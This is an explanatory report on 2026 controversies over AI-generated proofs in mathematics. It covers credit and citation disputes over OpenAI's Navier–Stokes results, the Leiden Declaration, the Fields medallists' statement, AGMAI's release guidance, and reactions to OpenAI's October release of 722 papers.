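The second offer also seems inconsistent with what Bubeck wrote in May, when he thought it wrong to single out the employees who ran the model and checked its proof. In September he was willing to make Buckmaster lead author of a paper about a proof Buckmaster had never seen. Buckmaster would have earned some credit by rewriting the proof, much as the nine mathematicians did in May, but the theorem would still have come from OpenAI's system.

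OpenAI also repeated the omission that Wood had complained about. The first version of its paper has 16 references, none to Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI apparently added references to their work within two days, since the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), dated 10 September, gives the paper's reference numbers for their work and Fan Zheng's. The society called OpenAI's strategy "closely related" to theirs.

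### The November papers

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the Euler equations without a force. Both proofs come with Lean versions. Tao describes the Euler paper as human-readable, while the Navier–Stokes paper still needs to be written up properly. Both papers have named human authors, and Tao's announcement mentions the heavy use of AI alongside their names.

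| Blowup result (2026) | First public announcement |
|---|---|
| Euler, smooth outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 7 September |
| Euler, no outside force | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November |

The November proof answers the better-known form of the question, which OpenAI's result had left open. It cannot show whether the pair would have solved the September version first if OpenAI had not worked on the problem. According to Tao, their new proof turns an approximate solution found by computer into an exact one, a different strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

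### Rules that would have settled these cases

OpenAI could have answered Kowal's question clearly in May by publishing a list of who did what. The model found the argument, Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Sawhney checked the argument. The list would also have named at least one person who takes responsibility for the text. OpenAI's statement on AI use already describes most of these steps, but without the names. In September, such a list would also have shown how much the staff guided the agents.

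One possible rule would require whoever publishes an AI's proof to cite the closest earlier work that specialists can find, whether or not the model used it. Nobody would then have to guess what had influenced the model. Under this rule, OpenAI would have cited Ellenberg and Venkatesh in May, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the first version of its September paper. A team without expertise in fluid dynamics would have had to ask specialists for help before publishing. The Leiden Declaration similarly calls for precise references.

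Mathematicians could decide priority by the date of the first public, checkable proof, which would divide credit for the four blowup results as in the table. OpenAI already accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result. But this rule rewards haste. The two had wanted to spend weeks making their proofs readable, and when they had to publish early, Buckmaster apologised that one paper was "AI slop". They could have avoided the rush if there had been a trusted place to deposit a dated Lean proof in confidence.

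Wang's question is about consent, so better citations can't resolve it. Authors could state in future whether companies may train models on their papers, but that would come too late for work companies have already used.

The argument over Codex is partly about whether a customer's unpublished drafts helped the model find the proof. If they did, the customer would deserve credit, just as a colleague does for sharing an idea in private. To find out, someone outside OpenAI would have to inspect its training records and the agents' logs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as who owns work done with AI tools, and whether AI companies are competing with their own customers.

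## What did mathematicians object to in the conduct of AI companies?

Critics objected that AI companies use mathematics as advertising, keep their best models private, pick the experts who comment on their results and leave other people to work out what the results mean. Hardly any critics disputed OpenAI's proof. Some mathematicians had begun drafting such complaints more than half a year before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. By October they were also arguing about whether companies should try to solve open problems with private models.

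### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University for a conference on the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). One member, Michael Harris, says in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that he first announced the project on 28 October 2025.

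That was almost seven months before OpenAI announced its result, so the declaration did not begin as a reaction to the result, although the group published it only 13 days after the announcement. The group's criticism of people who publicise results "often without any research paper" doesn't fit OpenAI's case well, because OpenAI had released a paper and nine expert commentaries.

The group starts from what it considers the values of mathematics. Proofs give certainty and explain why something is true. Named people answer for them, and anyone can in principle check them without secret knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians also decide for themselves which questions matter. The group thinks AI threatens all of this, especially for students, and asks individual mathematicians to:

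- disclose the AI and other software they use, in a separate section of each paper;
- help reviewers by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs;
- share data and software openly;
- take full responsibility for correctness and citations, whatever a tool contributed;
- give credit to people and never to an automated system;
- look for the sources behind an AI's ideas, and admit in the paper if they cannot find them;
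- explain AI results to journalists and the public;
- keep up with new tools, and welcome newcomers from other fields;
- consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary tool would do, even if it takes longer;
- withdraw from harmful work, and refuse partners who do not respect these values.

It calls on mathematical societies and funders to insist on peer-reviewed publication and set standards for AI-generated proofs. They should also draft licences that let authors keep their work out of training data, provide legal help to mathematicians negotiating with companies, and support laboratories independent of industry. It also calls on governments to regulate AI, strengthen authors' rights, pay for public computing, and consult experts instead of trusting press releases.

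The group asks less of the companies, since mathematicians have no formal say in their decisions. It asks that joint projects meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy. According to the group, companies care about mathematics because computers can check formal proofs without human help, which gives a model practically unlimited feedback during training. Companies also hope that the skills it learns will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. A mathematician who helps with this work may therefore contribute to products for warfare or mass surveillance.

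According to Gizmodo, the declaration had more than 130 signatories when it came out. The number had passed 2,300 by mid-June, and the declaration's website later listed 2,616. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which organises the ICM and oversees the Fields Medal, endorsed it. The IMU's vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that human judgement must guide the future of mathematical research. Christoph Sorger, its secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

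Some readers disagreed with the Leiden Declaration. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, admires its values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to serve those values. The demand for peer-reviewed journals may be an example, because a proof on an ordinary website can also be certain and open to inspection. The rule on credit is also hard to apply to the unit distance theorem, which the companion paper attributes to a model. The group answers that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

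### Harris's "missed opportunity"

Harris wrote *About that Erdős problem*, subtitled "Another missed opportunity for mathematicians", on Silicon Reckoner soon after the announcement. He criticizes the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, though he doesn't dispute the proof itself. They had the public's attention while many people were arguing about AI, and he thinks they almost entirely ignored that argument.

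Harris lists what else was happening that week. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and SpaceX had already filed to do so. Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, had introduced rules that would add such companies to its indices soon after they listed. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, so people whose pensions depend on the markets would share in the companies' losses as well as their profits. Audiences at graduation ceremonies had booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and other speakers. President Trump had again put off meaningful regulation of AI, which Harris blames on pressure from Silicon Valley.

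Harris then searches the commentaries for these concerns and cites only three remarks. He thinks Victor Wang came closest by asking about the social contract between mathematicians and AI companies, but Wang declined to comment further on where AI was heading. Harris finds Melanie Matchett Wood's warning about unreported failures sensible, but says it did not address the reasons for the public backlash. Timothy Gowers remarked in brackets that solving many problems might be too expensive, "not to mention environmentally unfriendly", unless models became more efficient.

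He expresses his opinion of the announcement through two quotations. In one, the computer scientist Cal Newport observes that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics, which suggests that OpenAI did not solve the problem in order to sell proofs to mathematicians. In the other, the environmental policy analyst Amanda Ianthe Greene asks who owns, controls and profits from AI. She argues that everyone should own it, because companies built it from everyone's work.

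Harris could reasonably expect the nine to think about how OpenAI would use their names, because those names helped the company tell the public how far AI had come. That is true even though OpenAI had asked them about a proof, and knowing number theory doesn't make someone an authority on share sales.

The timing is weaker evidence. Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* notes that reports of OpenAI's share plans appeared on the same day as its mathematical announcement. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date to impress investors, and work on the companion paper had begun at least 11 days earlier. Still, a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to make a result sound important. Álvaro Figueira, a researcher at the Portuguese institute INESC TEC, says in the institute's *Does Artificial Intelligence finally understand mathematics?*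 that enthusiasm is "rarely innocent" in such cases. He considers the result a genuine milestone, "but a modest one disguised as a revolution".

### Comments that OpenAI asked for

OpenAI chose the experts whose comments it released with its announcement, whereas a journal's editor chooses the referees for a paper and can reject it on their advice. Even if every comment is honest, OpenAI's choice affects which opinions the public hears. A company can approach people who are likely to be interested, and people who distrust it can refuse, but readers cannot tell how many did.

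This hardly matters for the proof, since other people have checked it and several Lean versions exist, but it matters more for opinions about the result's importance, which a computer can't check.

The best reply to the objection is that a company that wanted only praise would probably not have chosen Thomas Bloom, who had publicly accused OpenAI of "a dramatic misrepresentation" seven months earlier. The mathematicians also put their names to the result, which is why Figueira, who was tired of headlines about AI solving old problems, took this one more seriously. He says a mathematician can lose a lifetime's credibility in a single announcement.

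The companion paper also contains criticism. Wood complained about missing credit, Wang asked about consent, and Harris took all his examples of critical remarks from the nine commentaries. This is good evidence that the nine wrote freely. But a company approached these nine people, so they may still differ from mathematicians in general, and publishing some mild criticism can make an announcement more convincing.

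### Closed models and the choice of problems

Rodrigo Ochigame, another member of the Leiden group, thought that OpenAI had followed a familiar pattern. He told The New York Times, as quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), that the public gets "a flashy promotional video" while the company withholds the information needed to judge the result scientifically. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. He added that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, training data, computing use or any human-written prompts. The complaint about prompts is wrong, since OpenAI's paper prints the AI-written prompt. The other complaints are about the model, so publishing the proof doesn't resolve them.

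Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, explains why this secrecy does less harm in mathematics than elsewhere. Researchers in other fields who want to check a company's claims have to ask it for access. But as Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes, anyone can check a proof with "No API key, no compute parity, no permission". (An API key is a code that gives a customer access to a company's models.)

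Collas is nevertheless critical of the companies. He thinks the dispute is mainly about what a correct proof shows about a model's abilities, which outsiders can't test without access. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. He adds that the company trying to improve the measure in this case also sells it.

Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden group, says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that mathematicians, too, often "retreat behind closed doors" when they work on AI proofs, because so much commercial interest is now involved.

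The Leiden group also fears that companies will influence which questions mathematicians study. Researchers might favour problems that AI can handle over those that experts consider important, and universities might hire and fund people accordingly. Mathematicians who cannot get the best models, or do not want to use them, would then be at a disadvantage. In another post on Silicon Reckoner, Harris says that people in the technology industry often share a vision of mathematics without mathematicians, which he calls "a political intervention".

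The October release is a better example of a company's influence than the unit distance conjecture, because mathematicians had already considered the conjecture important for decades. The day after the release, Aaronson listed the results that would probably take up most of his attention over the coming weeks. He and other specialists had wanted many of those answers for years, but OpenAI chose when to release them and released them all at once.

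### Harsher criticism in August and September

OpenAI's ten results in August brought a more serious accusation, research misconduct, reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI's first press release about the non-sofic group seemed to overlook two recent papers that had come close to the same result. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said those papers showed that people had not reached a stalemate. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in their own paper, and blamed "the big PR machine". OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The correctness of the proofs doesn't resolve Fournier-Facio's complaint, which was about how OpenAI presented the results to the public.

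Collas gives OpenAI some credit for supplying Lean proofs with the same release and for following the Leiden Declaration by not claiming human authorship. But OpenAI named none of the people who had helped write the manuscript, so other mathematicians had nobody to contact.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that it came out of a week of discussions, and that the signatories considered the matter too urgent for a consultation like the one behind the Leiden Declaration. Like Tao in his July lecture, the signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to bring new ideas, whereas companies solve problems to measure their models. Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports their fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will destroy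 the conditions in which ideas grow. They still think AI could strengthen and speed up real mathematical research.

More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that what an AI produces may take many mathematicians to interpret, as some human proofs already do.

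In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but adds that mathematicians have not looked after students and ideas very well either. Gowers, a Fields medallist, chose not to sign and published his reasons.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred to set up an independent one, and on 21 September nine people announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members include Gowers and Wood, who had both written commentaries for the companion paper, as well as Tillmann and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that members are unpaid, that nobody from OpenAI takes part in their conversations, and that they have accepted no limits on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality.

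OpenAI already had a large number of unpublished results and wanted advice on how to release them. AGMAI consulted mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and on 29 September published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they had significant results anyway, it asked them to publish these as soon as possible and help pay for the work of understanding them, with independent non-profit organisations deciding how to spend the money. The mathematician Matteo Capucci liked the advice and highlighted a further point, that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models (Capucci, 2026).

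### The October release

OpenAI published its 722 papers a week later and followed only part of this advice. Most of the figures in the table are from Leech and colleagues.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release on 6 October |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
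| The number of similar problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems, 372 with results |
| An explanation of how the company chose the problems | None, according to Henry Wilton |
| Deposit in an archive that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a membership organisation, condemned the release the next day on its *Statements* (2026) page. Tao reposted the text on his blog as *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). AHM wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It accused OpenAI of disregarding AGMAI's main request and the norms of research, and it denied that the release advanced mathematics. It called publishing over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". AHM urged mathematicians to stop working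 with OpenAI.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied on 9 October in an update to his post *The Mathocalypse*. He compared AHM's sentence about who had asked for the work to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. He called it "totally untenable" to object that companies spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their problems, and gave three reasons:

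- AHM had not shown that holding back would serve the public, as opposed to some mathematicians' careers.
- Anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, even "a hated corporation".
- Nobody could enforce such a rule, because anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription would soon have the same abilities.

His first reason is the strongest. AHM appeals to the public interest in its statement but doesn't explain how having the proofs makes the public worse off. AHM could have used AGMAI's argument that companies leave a lot of work to others when they publish proofs nobody understands.

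The other two reasons are weaker against what AHM wrote. AHM objected to tests on internal models, and that objection would be much weaker if everyone could use the same models. A boycott also doesn't need to be enforced, since each mathematician can decide whether to work with OpenAI. For some, it would have meant a significant change, because about 40 had met at the company's offices in August and Jacob Tsimerman had joined its staff.

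Aaronson and AHM also disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed AGMAI's advice. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on the group's recommendation, while AHM accused OpenAI of ignoring the advice. Each claim had some basis, since AGMAI had asked companies not to produce such results in private but to publish any they had. OpenAI had obtained many of the results before AGMAI gave this advice, so it could not have followed the first part for those. At least one of the papers is dated 5 October, six days after the advice, though the model may have found that result earlier.

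Both sides want people to understand mathematics and want mathematicians to pressure AI companies, but they disagree about whether an unexplained proof counts as progress. Aaronson has no doubt that once specialists understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could do new things with them, some of which would be useful in practice.

AHM says companies should stop testing advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson would let them continue, but wants them to treat mathematicians and computer scientists better. He thinks it's much more important for them to control the pace of AI progress, work out how to keep AI aligned with human intentions and prevent a catastrophe. Unlike AGMAI, he doesn't propose detailed rules for publishing proofs.

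The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a new request from AGMAI on 27 October. OpenAI had asked certain scientists to lead some further work and had delayed its release until a Lean version was complete. AGMAI said it had great respect for those scientists but wanted everyone to have the same access. Since OpenAI now said the Lean version was finished, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" to wait any longer.
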